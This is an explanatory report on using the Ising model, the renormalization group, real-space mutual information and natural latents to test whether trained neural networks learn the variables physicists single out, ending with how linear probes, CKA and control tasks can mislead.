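# Experimental tests of physics-based theories of abstraction on trained neural networks

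## Coarse-graining, relevant operators and the Ising model

Statistical physics deals with systems that have too many parts to follow one by one, such as the molecules in a flask of gas or the atomic magnets in a bar of iron. One of its main tools is coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. A complete description of the gas would need the position and velocity of every molecule, but temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict how the gas will behave in a larger machine. For some systems, physicists can work out exactly which variables still matter after coarse-graining.

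Artificial neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind current AI systems, also reduce detailed inputs to fewer quantities. A network that labels photographs takes in many pixel values and outputs a label. In between, it computes other quantities, which are determined by training rather than chosen by hand. Some researchers expect these to be the quantities a physicist would single out. Testing this requires a system for which the physicist's answer is beyond dispute, and many of the experiments use the Ising model, a roughly century-old model of a magnet.

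### The Ising model

Ernst Ising and his adviser Wilhelm Lenz devised the model as a stripped-down ferromagnet. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, describes it as a shortcut that keeps the main qualitative features of the real thing. Every site of a grid carries a spin s, which is either +1 or −1. In the two-dimensional version the grid is usually square, so each spin has four neighbours. The energy of a configuration is

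E = −J Σ s_i s_j − H Σ s_i

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pairs and the second over all sites. With J positive, a pair that agrees has lower energy than a pair that disagrees. H stands for an external magnetic field. At temperature T a configuration occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/T), so only the ratios K = J/T and h = H/T matter. K is the coupling. If J sets the unit of energy, then K is simply 1/T.

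At high temperature K is small and the spins behave almost like independent coin flips. At low temperature most of them line up. The average spin, called the magnetization, measures this alignment. On an infinite square lattice with no field, it is exactly zero above the critical temperature T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269, which corresponds to K ≈ 0.441. Below T_c it is non-zero and can have either sign. Its size is exactly M = [1 − sinh(2/T)^(−4)]^(1/8). This is 0.91 at T = 2.0, 0.78 at T = 2.2 and 0.61 at T = 2.26, and it falls to zero at T_c, less than 0.01 higher.

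This change of behaviour is a phase transition. Its order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other, is the magnetization. The correlation length is the typical distance over which the fluctuations of one spin are related to those of another. It is short when the lattice is hot and grows without limit as T approaches T_c, so a lattice at the critical temperature has patches of aligned spins of every size.

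Strictly, all of this holds only for an infinite lattice. The probability weights of a finite lattice add up to a finite sum of exponentials, which, as Kadanoff points out, varies smoothly with K and h and cannot contain a jump or a kink. A simulation therefore shows a steep but smooth change, which is steeper on larger lattices. These departures from the infinite-lattice result are called finite-size effects. They also shift the apparent critical temperature, because the correlation length cannot exceed the width of the lattice. Taylor (2023), in *A Deep Dive into the Connections Between the Renormalization Group*, a Caltech undergraduate thesis, fitted simulated lattices and found a critical coupling of 0.4388 rather than 0.4407. That puts the transition at T ≈ 2.279, and Taylor attributes the shift to the limited size of the lattice.

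### One step of the renormalization group

In 1966 Leo Kadanoff suggested replacing each block of neighbouring spins with a single spin that points the same way as the majority. According to *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022), he argued that this amounts to changing the scale and parameters of the original model. A few years later Kenneth Wilson put the idea into a general framework that physicists call the renormalization group (RG).

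To carry out one RG step, one first divides the lattice into blocks and chooses a rule that assigns a coarse variable to each block. Next, one sums out the detail by adding up, for each coarse configuration, the probabilities of all the detailed configurations that lead to it. The resulting probability distribution over coarse configurations can be written as a new energy function with new couplings. Finally, one rescales by dividing all distances by the block width, measured in lattice spacings, so that the new lattice has the same spacing as the old one and the old and new couplings can be compared directly.

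The summing-out is exact. Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021) explain in *Towards quantifying information flows* that the average of any coarse quantity is the same whether one computes it from the detailed distribution or from the coarse one. The average of a fine-grained quantity generally can't be computed from the coarse distribution, because it depends on details that distribution no longer contains.

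The one-dimensional Ising model, a chain of spins with no field, shows the whole procedure in a few lines. Here the blocking rule is the simplest possible one, keeping every second spin and dropping the rest (physicists call this decimation). Take a spin s that sits between two survivors, a and b. Summing over its two values gives

e^(K(a+b)) + e^(−K(a+b)) = 2 cosh(K(a+b)).

If a and b agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, it equals 2. The dropped spin has left behind a preference for agreement between its neighbours, and a direct coupling K′ between a and b reproduces that preference exactly. A coupling K′ makes agreement more likely than disagreement by a factor e^(2K′), so

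e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, which is the same as tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

A constant factor is left over as well, but it multiplies every configuration equally and has no effect on the probabilities.

The second form of the result can be understood through the correlations between spins. In this chain, the correlation between neighbouring spins is tanh K, and between spins two sites apart it is (tanh K)². Dropping every second spin turns second-nearest neighbours into nearest neighbours, so the new coupling must give neighbouring spins the same correlation that spins two sites apart had in the old chain.

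At T = 2, K starts at 0.5. The first step reduces it to about 0.217, the second to about 0.046 and the third to about 0.002. After three steps, one spin in eight remains, and the remaining spins are practically independent. A colder chain takes more steps. Starting from K = 3, the first three steps give 2.65, 2.31 and 1.96, and K keeps falling. The correlation length, measured in units of the current spacing, halves at each step, as *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) notes. The coupling weakens from any finite starting value, so every chain above zero temperature looks disordered at large enough scales. *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) uses this to show that the one-dimensional model has no phase transition.

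On a square lattice, the same method produces new kinds of coupling at the first step. A dropped spin now has four neighbours, a, b, c and d, and summing over it gives 2 cosh(K(a+b+c+d)), which takes three different values depending on how many of the four agree. No single coupling between nearest surviving spins can reproduce all three. An exact answer also needs diagonal couplings and a four-spin term, and the next step generates still more terms. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) calls this proliferation of interactions typical of decimation. Anyone applying RG to a two-dimensional lattice therefore has to choose which couplings to keep, and leaving out the others reduces accuracy.

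### Fixed points, relevant operators and universality

The full set of couplings (nearest-neighbour, diagonal, four-spin, field and so on) can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a very large space. Each RG step moves the point, except at a fixed point, which it leaves unchanged. A step with block width b divides the correlation length by b, so the correlation length at a fixed point must be zero or infinite. The chain has a fixed point with zero correlation length at K = 0, which is infinite temperature. With no field, its other fixed point is at zero temperature, where the correlation length is infinite. In two dimensions there is a third, at a finite coupling, which governs the phase transition at T_c.

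Suppose a system starts a small distance u from such a point in some direction. After one step the deviation is b^y · u, where the exponent y depends on the direction. If y is positive, the deviation grows at every step and physicists call the direction relevant. If y is negative, the deviation shrinks and the direction is irrelevant. If y = 0, the direction is marginal. An "operator" here is the quantity that a coupling multiplies in the energy, such as the sum of all spins, which the field h multiplies.

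The critical point of the two-dimensional Ising model has two relevant operators. The thermal operator has coupling t = (T − T_c)/T_c, the relative distance from the critical temperature, and exponent y_t = 1. The magnetic operator has coupling h and exponent y_h = 15/8. Each step of coarse-graining in blocks of width 2 therefore doubles t and multiplies h by about 3.67. After five steps, a lattice one per cent above T_c looks 32 per cent above it, and a field of 0.001 has grown to about 0.66.

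By contrast, the effect of the lattice's shape fades. A square lattice is not the same in every direction, which causes a small deviation from circular symmetry near the critical point. The review *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* gives the exponent for the resulting corrections as exactly 2 on the square lattice, so each doubling of scale cuts them by a factor of four. After the same five steps, about a thousandth is left. On a triangular lattice the exponent is 4, so the corrections vanish faster.

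At large scales, a description of a nearly critical lattice needs to track only how strongly the spins point one way and how much neighbouring spins agree, because the effects of all other details of the couplings fade. A theory of abstraction based on RG would predict that a good learner represents those two quantities.

The two numbers y_t and y_h also determine the critical exponents, which describe how measurable quantities grow or shrink near the transition. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, works through most of the arithmetic. The values are all exact and are based on Lars Onsager's 1944 solution.

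| Exponent | Exact value | What it describes | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 1/y_t | 1 | Correlation length grows as \|t\|^(−ν) | Halving the distance to T_c doubles the correlation length |
| β = (2 − y_h)/y_t | 1/8 | Magnetization below T_c falls as \|t\|^β | Halving the distance to T_c lowers it by only 8 per cent |
| γ = (2y_h − 2)/y_t | 7/4 | Response to a weak field grows as \|t\|^(−γ) | Halving the distance to T_c multiplies it by 3.4 |
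| δ = y_h/(2 − y_h) | 15 | Magnetization at T_c grows as h^(1/δ) | Doubling a weak field raises it by 5 per cent |
| η = 4 − 2y_h | 1/4 | Correlation at T_c falls with distance r as r^(−η) | Doubling the distance lowers it by 16 per cent |

Each coarse-graining step of width 2 halves the correlation length and multiplies t by 2^(y_t). After enough steps, t is about 1 and the correlation length is about one lattice spacing. Counting the halvings shows that the original correlation length scales as t^(−1/y_t), where t is its starting value, so ν = 1/y_t.

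Two systems that differ only in irrelevant directions end up near the same fixed point and share all of these exponents. This is called universality, and Robert Griffiths and Kadanoff each formulated it explicitly in 1971. For example, switching to a triangular grid raises the critical temperature to about 3.64 but leaves ν at 1 and β at 1/8. Properties that do affect the exponents include the number of dimensions, the symmetry of the spins and, for long-range couplings, how fast the couplings decay with distance. Universality also applies across materials, so a fluid at its critical point has the same exponents as a three-dimensional Ising magnet.

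### From magnets to learned systems

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2021 that something similar holds for the world in general. His natural abstraction hypothesis has three parts: the information about a system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself, a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries, and those summaries are the concepts people use every day. As an example of the first part, a gear in a gearbox consists of an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but its effect on the rest of the machine depends on one number, its angle of rotation, because noise in between wipes out information about the individual atoms.

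Wentworth was motivated by the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People care about trees, cars and other people, and nobody knows how to define these in terms of atoms. If a trained network forms the same concepts without being given definitions, one could look for them inside it and refer to them directly. Getting the network to pursue what people want is much harder if it forms very different concepts.

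His first numerical check used a network of 50,000 random variables, each a noisy linear combination of a few nearby ones. He picked two distant neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables and counted the independent combinations of variables in the first that had any measurable relation to the second. There were at most seven, and probably about three. When he used a different distant neighbourhood as the target, two of the summary variables were almost the same, with correlations around 0.996. This supports the first part of the hypothesis for one simple class of systems, but it doesn't test the second part because the experiment involved no learning.

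The second part, convergence, is the contested one. People have nearly identical brains but still divide up the world differently. Traditional Polynesian navigators and Western sailors, for instance, had great difficulty understanding each other's ways of describing a voyage. Wentworth answers that learners may pick different concepts depending on what they need, but that they pick from a discrete set. In his view, a mind may lack the concept of a tree, but it won't have a slightly different version of it. Experiments can test this claim about trained systems.

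The connection to RG is close. A relevant variable is one whose influence persists at large distances, and physicists measure this with real-space mutual information, the information that a block's coarse variable carries about the block's distant surroundings. A second group, Lauren Greenspan and colleagues at the research organisation PIBBSS, started from physics. In 2025 they set out a programme for using renormalization in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) turned that programme into a research agenda.

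Greenspan and colleagues object that existing interpretability tools give no guarantee about what they leave out. A tool may describe 95 per cent of a network's activity (an illustrative figure) while a dangerous behaviour depends on the other 5 per cent. The renormalisation group (RG) suggests what a guarantee could look like, because near a fixed point physicists can bound how much the discarded details affect large-scale behaviour. The researchers want an equivalent guarantee for networks, that disturbances among the features judged irrelevant cannot change a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount.

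They acknowledge that neural networks lack the obvious notion of distance that a lattice has, and that it is unclear what should play the part of scale. Candidates include the depth of a layer, the length of a text and the noise level in an image generator. There is also no fundamental reason why the space of networks should contain fixed points. Erdmenger and colleagues had already warned against reading too much into the resemblance between layers and RG steps. They note that variables can be summed out layer by layer in any hierarchical probability model, and that this does not explain how networks learn. Training changes the couplings in response to data, whereas RG fixes them by requiring the coarse distribution to match the detailed one.

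### Why the tests use lattices

With so many open choices, an experiment on photographs or English text would be hard to interpret. If a network's internal variables did not match the predicted ones, the theory might be wrong, or the researcher might have predicted the wrong variables. Greenspan and colleagues therefore call for starting with toy systems whose structure is known.

The Ising model meets that need unusually well. Physicists know its relevant operators and exponents exactly, and they can generate as many sample configurations as they like at any temperature. Even small lattices give estimates close to the exact values. *Another Monte Carlo Renormalization Group Algorithm* obtained ν = 1.03 ± 0.03 from a lattice only 8 spins wide.

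Exact exponents also make it possible to check the calculation a network is compared with. Before testing any network, Taylor coarse-grained simulated lattices in the ordinary way and compared the resulting ν with the exact value of 1. The estimate was 0.999 with an assumed critical coupling of 0.435, which allows for the lattice's finite size, and 1.107 with 0.44, which is closer to the infinite-lattice value. With further coarse-graining steps that kept only the nearest-neighbour coupling, the estimate fell from 0.999 to 0.93, then 0.857, then 0.698. A network that gave 0.698 would have matched a faulty calculation, and nobody could have detected the fault without the exact exponent.

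This convenience has a drawback, because a network may well compute the Ising model's two relevant operators for reasons unrelated to renormalization. The operators are a sum of spins and a sum of products of neighbouring spins, which are about as simple as functions of a lattice get.

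## What the theories predict about a trained network

Predictions about what a network will keep, what it will discard and in which order would provide stronger evidence than the presence of two simple sums. Such predictions can start from RG, the information a region carries about distant regions, conditional independence, or the prediction of the future. None of these theories is specifically about neural networks, so each needs extra assumptions before it applies to one, especially about what training rewards.

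### From relevant operators to features

RG describes couplings, and to relate these to features it helps to describe an operator by its scaling dimension Δ, which equals 2 − y on a two-dimensional lattice. At the critical point, the correlation between an operator's values at two places falls with their distance r as r^(−2Δ). The magnetic operator has Δ = 1/8, and the thermal operator, which measures agreement between neighbours, has Δ = 1. Moving two places ten times further apart therefore leaves 56 per cent of the correlation between their spins, but only 1 per cent of the correlation between their local energies.

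RG predicts that a network that summarizes each block of spins to predict distant parts of the lattice will keep the relevant operators, starting with the most relevant. In testable terms, a network with room for one number per block should keep the magnetization, and if it has room for a second, it should add the energy.

The derivation makes three assumptions that RG doesn't guarantee: the network's layers are too narrow to copy every spin, training rewards long-range prediction, and the data come from near the critical point, where these exponents apply.

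### Real-space mutual information

Long-range prediction can itself be the training objective. Divide the lattice into a block V, a buffer around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer, and let H be a coarse variable that depends on the spins in V. The real-space mutual information (RSMI) of H is

I(H:E) = Σ P(h,e) log [ P(h,e) / (P(h) P(e)) ]

where the sum runs over the values h of H and the configurations e of E. It is zero if H and E are independent, and it can't exceed one bit if H is a single binary variable. The buffer is there because spins just outside the block are strongly correlated with those just inside, and without it H would track these short-range correlations. The prediction is that learned features maximise I(H:E), given how many features there are and what values they can take.

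Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, turned this into an algorithm. It uses three restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), two-layer generative networks of visible and hidden units with no connections within a layer. Two of them learn the probabilities of configurations, one for the block V alone and one for V and its environment E together. Contrastive divergence, the usual training method for RBMs, adjusts their weights until each network's distribution resembles the data. The third RBM has H as its hidden units, and its weights determine how H depends on V. Training adjusts these weights to increase an estimate of I(H:E), which the algorithm computes using the other two networks. The trained rule then assigns a coarse variable to every block, and the procedure repeats on the smaller lattice.

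On 2×2 blocks of the two-dimensional Ising model, a single hidden unit gave all four spins equal weight, which reproduces Kadanoff's block spin. With four hidden units, each unit coupled to a different spin, as expected when there are enough units to represent every spin. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then iterated the procedure, starting from lattices 128 spins wide. They located the critical temperature to within 1 per cent and estimated ν as 1.0 ± 0.15, a range that includes 0.857, one of Taylor's faulty estimates.

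The best variable isn't always an average. For the one-dimensional chain, Koch-Janusz and Ringel used an approximate formula for the information to compare three ways of compressing a long block into one spin. Copying one end spin (decimation, the standard rule for this chain) captures twice as much information as a majority vote between the two end spins. A majority vote over the whole block captures almost nothing if the block is long, because most of the spins are in the interior and have little connection to the outside.

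The dimer model is a harder test because its relevant variables look nothing like its parts. A dimer covers one edge of a square lattice, every site touches exactly one dimer, and all allowed coverings are equally likely. Each covering can be translated into a surface of varying height, and the slope of that surface behaves like an electric field, which is the relevant variable at large scales. The field is strong where the dimers form a staggered pattern and averages to zero where they form columns. Given two hidden units on an 8×8 block and no information about the translation into heights, the algorithm learned weight patterns that respond to the vertical field and to the sum of the vertical and horizontal fields.

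### A faster estimator

Estimating mutual information this way was slow. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) replaced the RBMs with two networks that train together. One computes a weighted sum of the block's spins and converts it into a nearly binary H. The other, the critic, scores any pair of an H and an environment. Each training step uses K samples. The critic scores every H against every environment, and the scores are converted into probabilities that a given pair came from the same lattice. The average logarithm of the probability of the true pairs, plus log K, is a lower bound on I(H:E). Training adjusts both networks' weights to raise this bound.

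A magnetized lattice illustrates the bound. Below T_c, a sample is mostly up or mostly down, so knowing H = up rules out half of the K environments. The best critic then assigns probability 2/K to the true partner, which gives a bound of log K + log(2/K) = log 2, or one bit. The estimator gave one bit below T_c regardless of buffer width. Well above T_c, the information fell exponentially as the buffer widened.

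The learned weights also changed with temperature. On 4×4 blocks, they were uniform at low temperature and random at high temperature, where there is no long-range information to capture. At T_c, they concentrated on the edge of the block. For a critical lattice, RSMI therefore predicts the magnetization of the block's boundary, so comparing a network's features with the plain block average could show a mismatch even if the theory were right.

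A companion paper, *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021), applied the estimator to dimers that prefer to lie parallel to their neighbours. Below a temperature of about 0.65, the dimers settle into one of four columnar patterns. With two binary variables per block, the estimator found exactly two bits of information, enough to identify the pattern. One of the learned filters was an order parameter that physicists had already constructed by hand. At very high temperature, correlations computed with another filter gave a scaling dimension of 1.00037, where theory predicts 1.

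### Why maximising information finds scaling operators

These matches have a mathematical explanation, at least at critical points. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, start from the information bottleneck, a method from compression theory. It looks for the rule P(h|v) that minimises

I(V:H) − β I(H:E).

The first term penalizes information that H retains about the block, while the second rewards information that H retains about the environment. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. When β is small, the best rule retains nothing about the block. As β rises past a threshold, it becomes worthwhile to keep one feature, and further features are added at higher thresholds.

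Gordon and colleagues put the lattice on a cylinder of circumference L and separate the block from the environment with a buffer of length L_B. They build the cylinder ring by ring with a transfer matrix, whose entries give the statistical weight of placing one ring next to another. Each eigenvector of this matrix corresponds to an operator. The ratio of the operator's eigenvalue to the largest eigenvalue is e^(−2πΔ/L), so each ring of buffer weakens the operator's influence by that factor. The whole buffer of L_B rings weakens it by a factor of e^(−2πΔL_B/L).

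For a buffer as long as the circumference, this comes to 46 per cent for the Ising model's magnetic operator and 0.2 per cent for its thermal operator. The relative gap widens as the buffer gets longer, until the optimal H depends on the block only through the operator with the smallest Δ. For the Ising model, the optimal H is the magnetization of the ring facing the environment, which agrees with the edge-weighted filters. The first feature should enter at β = e^(4πΔL_B/L), or about 4.8 in this example.

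RSMI is the limiting case in which β is very large and H has a fixed number of values. The link to RG is derived for a critical system with short-range interactions, a long buffer, and a single operator with the lowest scaling dimension. Gordon and colleagues checked the formula numerically on a critical Ising cylinder only three spins around and found excellent agreement. The prediction that the most relevant feature comes first is better supported than any ranking of later features. For those, Gordon and colleagues point to the Gaussian field theory, a simpler model in which one can calculate the whole series of thresholds.

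### The same data with an ordinary objective

All of these networks were trained on I(H:E) or a very similar objective. Their success shows that the objective selects relevant operators and that the optimisation works, but not whether a network trained for an ordinary purpose, such as labelling phases or reproducing the data, ends up with the same variables. Only networks trained for such purposes can test the claim that learners in general converge on the physicist's variables.

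Koch-Janusz and Ringel compared an RSMI network with an RBM trained by contrastive divergence on the same dimer data. They added noise to the data in the form of extra spins, strongly coupled in pairs. The two spins in a pair fluctuate together but have no connection to the dimers or to any other pair, so they don't matter at large scales. The RSMI network gave them no weight. With few hidden units, the RBM coupled strongly to individual spin pairs, so using those units to coarse-grain the system would have discarded the dimers at the first step.

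Contrastive divergence trains a network to reproduce the distribution of the data. One hidden unit can capture the regular pattern of two spins moving together, whereas dimers form many different textures. Once the RBM had enough hidden units to cover all the pairs, it learned extended dimer patterns, but these looked more like the columnar arrangement, whose field is zero, than the staggered one.

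This result counts against the idea that fitting data well is enough to produce relevant operators. It is narrow, though, because it covers one shallow architecture, uses noise designed to compete with the signal, and relies on comparing pictures of weights by eye. The competing noise makes the test informative because, on a plain Ising lattice, a sum of nearby spins is both a strong local pattern and an approximation to the relevant operator, so the two objectives can easily lead to the same features.

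### Natural latents and conditional independence

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis leads to a different kind of prediction. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines a natural latent as a variable Λ that meets two conditions for two or more parts of a system, such as distant chunks of a gas. The parts must be independent of each other once Λ is known (mediation), and each part alone must be enough to determine Λ (redundancy). The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be determined from any large chunk and the chunks share no other information.

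Mediation alone would be too weak, since conditioning on a complete copy of one part also makes the parts independent. The redundancy condition rules out such copies. A mediator must carry all the information the parts share, and a redundant variable contains only shared information, so a natural latent is a function of every other mediator. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that a variable guaranteed to be a function of whatever mediator another learner uses must be a natural latent. Both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

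The theorem implies that if a network's internal variables mediate between two parts of the data, one can compute the natural latent from them, though the network may also contain much more information. The theorem assumes that the network has learned the correct joint distribution of the parts, that its activations act as a mediator, and that a natural latent exists, which Wentworth and Lorell stress is not always the case. A network that only outputs a phase label doesn't define a distribution over spins, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

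Below T_c, the Ising model has an approximate natural latent for large, distant blocks. The latent is whether the lattice is magnetized up or down, the same single bit that RSMI finds. Each block shows this direction, and given the direction, the blocks are nearly independent. At exactly T_c, the conditions for a natural latent fail for blocks about as wide as the gap between them, because such blocks share some information but neither determines what is shared. The natural latent theorem is therefore least useful at T_c, where RG is most precise. If the data set mixes many temperatures, the temperature is also a natural latent, as in the gas.

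RSMI and conditional independence are connected. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, prove that in a chain with short-range interactions, if H keeps all the information its block has about the environment, then the coarse variables beyond its immediate neighbours on the left are independent of those on the right, given H. Under mild extra assumptions, the result extends to higher dimensions, with a wall of blocks replacing the single block. But researchers usually fix the number and type of coarse variables in advance, so H often can't keep everything. In a long block of the Ising chain, the left end carries information about the left side and the right end about the right side, and one binary H can't hold both. Copying the spin at one end into H still makes the two sides independent given H, so full information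 is sufficient for independence but not necessary.

In an online discussion of Wentworth's work, a commenter proposed training a network to read Ising configurations, or pictures of cats, and output a set of variables Λ. The loss would penalise dependence between the parts of the input given Λ, measured as the divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions. A second penalty, on the information in Λ, would stop the network from copying the input. The experimenter would then compare Λ with the variables physicists use and with those inside networks trained on ordinary tasks. The commenter also suggested attaching a small read-out network to Λ and checking whether it performs as well as a conventional network.

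The comparison with ordinary networks is the valuable part, because the first network only shows what the objective produces. The choice of parts also matters. If every spin counts as a part, energy and magnetization fail as Λ, since neighbours remain correlated when both totals are known. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, the spins on the black squares succeed as Λ because no two white squares are neighbours, but they make up half the lattice and are hardly an abstraction. Using distant blocks as the parts avoids the problem. The commenter expected ordinary networks to match Λ only if they had to solve several tasks on the same data, since a single task may not require all of the variables.

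### Predicting the future from the past

Theories of prediction apply to sequences. They treat two pasts as equivalent if both give the same probabilities for every possible future. The equivalence class of a past is a minimal sufficient statistic, which means that it keeps everything the past reveals about the future and that merging any two classes would lose some of that information. For a process with hidden states, the same information is in the belief state, which is the probability distribution over those states given the observations so far.

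A network that predicts the next symbol reaches the lowest possible loss only when its outputs equal the true conditional probabilities. Pasts that imply different probabilities for the next symbol must therefore produce different activations. Some pasts imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. A network that processes the sequence step by step and carries information forward only in its internal state must represent these pasts differently too, but one that can look back at the whole past could distinguish them later. The theory also assumes that training gets close to the optimum. The loss does not discourage the network from keeping more information than it needs, so the theory assumes that something else does.

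When the Ising chain at T = 2 is read from left to right, the next spin agrees with the last one with probability 73 per cent. Earlier spins add no information, so the last spin is the minimal sufficient statistic. If the temperature differs from chain to chain, the network also has to estimate it from the spins seen so far, which requires the fraction of neighbouring pairs that have agreed and the number of pairs observed. Changing the data set therefore adds variables that the network needs, even though the Ising model and the next-spin task are the same.

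### The prediction depends on the task

The two-dimensional Ising model shows the effect of the training task just as clearly. By the factorization theorem of statistics, a summary t(s) of a configuration s is sufficient for a parameter θ exactly when the probability of s splits into two factors, g(t(s), θ) · k(s), where the second doesn't involve θ. With no external field, the probability at temperature T is

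P(s | T) = e^(−E(s)/T) / Z(T)

where Z(T) is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all configurations. The configuration enters only through its energy E(s), so the energy is sufficient for the temperature. It is also minimal, because the relative probability of two configurations with different energies changes with T.

A network trained to estimate temperature from such lattices therefore needs only the energy. So does a network that labels lattices as above or below T_c, since that label depends only on T. The magnetization, which RG ranks first, adds no information in either case. A network that ignored the magnetization would not refute RG, because the task doesn't reward long-range prediction. Finding the energy in the network would not confirm RG either, since the factorization theorem predicts it without reference to scale.

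When the external field varies from sample to sample along with the temperature, the probability is proportional to e^(KA + hM), where A is the sum of products of neighbouring spins and M is the sum of all spins. Estimating K and h requires both sums, which are equivalent to the zero-field energy and the magnetization. If the field were fixed at a known value, the total energy, including the field term, would again be enough to find the temperature.

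No network could reconstruct every spin in a 4×4 lattice from the energy and magnetization alone. If its opposite edges join, the lattice has 65,536 configurations but only 15 possible energies and 17 possible magnetizations, which give at most 255 combinations. 20,524 of the configurations have zero energy. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, must therefore keep other details. If its middle layer is narrow, what it keeps depends on how the loss counts errors. Gordon and colleagues likewise describe features of data as relevant only relative to a task.

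### What the predictions leave open

Even with the task fixed, a sufficient variable can take many forms. If the energy is sufficient, so is its negative, its cube, or any other invertible function of it. A and M could equally appear as A + M and A − M. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are unique only in that any two are functions of each other. RSMI has the same freedom because, as Koch-Janusz and Ringel note, re-encoding the spins invertibly doesn't change mutual information.

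In these experiments, networks encoded the same information in different ways. When Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their network four hidden units for four Ising spins, one unit took the opposite sign from the spin it tracked. In the low-temperature dimer model, Gökmen and colleagues obtained different pairs of filters from independent runs. One pair labels two of the four columnar patterns (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), while another labels the same two (+1, +1) and (−1, +1). Each pair distinguishes all four patterns, so neither is more correct.

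A network may also keep more information than it needs. Its first layer could be an invertible function of the whole input, and would then preserve the energy, the magnetization and every other function of the spins. A test of a theory of abstraction therefore has to examine what later layers discard, or which variables are easy to read. Testing which variables are easy to read requires an assumption about how the network encodes them, which none of the theories includes. A scrambled but invertible code for the energy would satisfy every condition of sufficiency, but a researcher looking for a unit, or a weighted sum of units, that increases with the energy would miss it.

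## Reading a variable out of a network, and how probes mislead

Researchers usually deal with this problem by assuming that the network encodes the variable in a simple way. They record the network's activations, the numbers its units output, for many lattices and check whether some weighted sum of these activations tracks the energy. The next layer also begins by taking weighted sums of these activations, so it could use a variable in this form directly.

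### Four ways to read out a variable

A linear probe fits the weighted sum by least squares. If a is the list of activations and z the variable, the probe predicts ẑ = w·a + c, and its score is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of z and the sums run over samples that the fit did not use. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The reverse fit is a regression that predicts the activations from the variable. Its R² is the share of the activations' total variance that the variable accounts for. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) describes networks trained to predict the next step of a random walk that must end at a given point on a grid. Three numbers summarize the walk so far: its average displacement in each of the two directions and the logarithm of its length. In transformers, these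 numbers accounted for 86 to 99 per cent of the variance in an early layer of 32 to 128 units. Recurrent networks, which read the walk one step at a time, predicted the next step equally well. A probe could recover the three numbers from them too, but the numbers accounted for only part of the activations' variance.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares two whole sets of activations. Put them in tables X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

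CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains the score as the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, one per network, that compare every input with every other. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor leaves it unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others does not, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out. Y can also be a theoretical variable instead of a second network. (Comparisons between different networks have further problems, which a later section covers.)

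These scores can disagree widely. Suppose a layer has two units, one that equals the energy and has variance 1, and another that is unrelated to the energy and has variance 9. A linear probe for the energy scores 1 because it can read the energy exactly from the first unit. The reverse fit gives only 0.1, and CKA between the layer and the energy is only 0.11, because the energy accounts for just a tenth of the layer's variance.

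None of the three methods shows whether the network uses the variable. One can test this by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output. To delete a direction u of unit length, one replaces a with a − (u·(a − ā))u, which fixes the component along u at its average. One can also shift that component or swap in its value from another input. If a network that labels phases relies on an energy encoded along u, deleting u should make it less accurate, and shifting an ordered lattice's component to a value typical of hot lattices should change the label. The network may also encode the energy elsewhere, so it is worth fitting a new probe after the deletion to check that the variable is gone.

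### Probes that compute the variable themselves

A probe with its own hidden layer could learn to multiply neighbouring spins and add up the products. It would then predict the energy well from a layer that preserves the spins in some form, even if the network had computed nothing.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing words. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 on the control. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.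 It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one, though their accuracy on the real task differed by only 0.1 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists selectivity as a baseline for probes, despite a known weakness. The method assumes that a network's activations can't contain the control task's random labels, but activations that identify a word also identify whatever label the experimenter attached to it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on the control task and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested otherwise.

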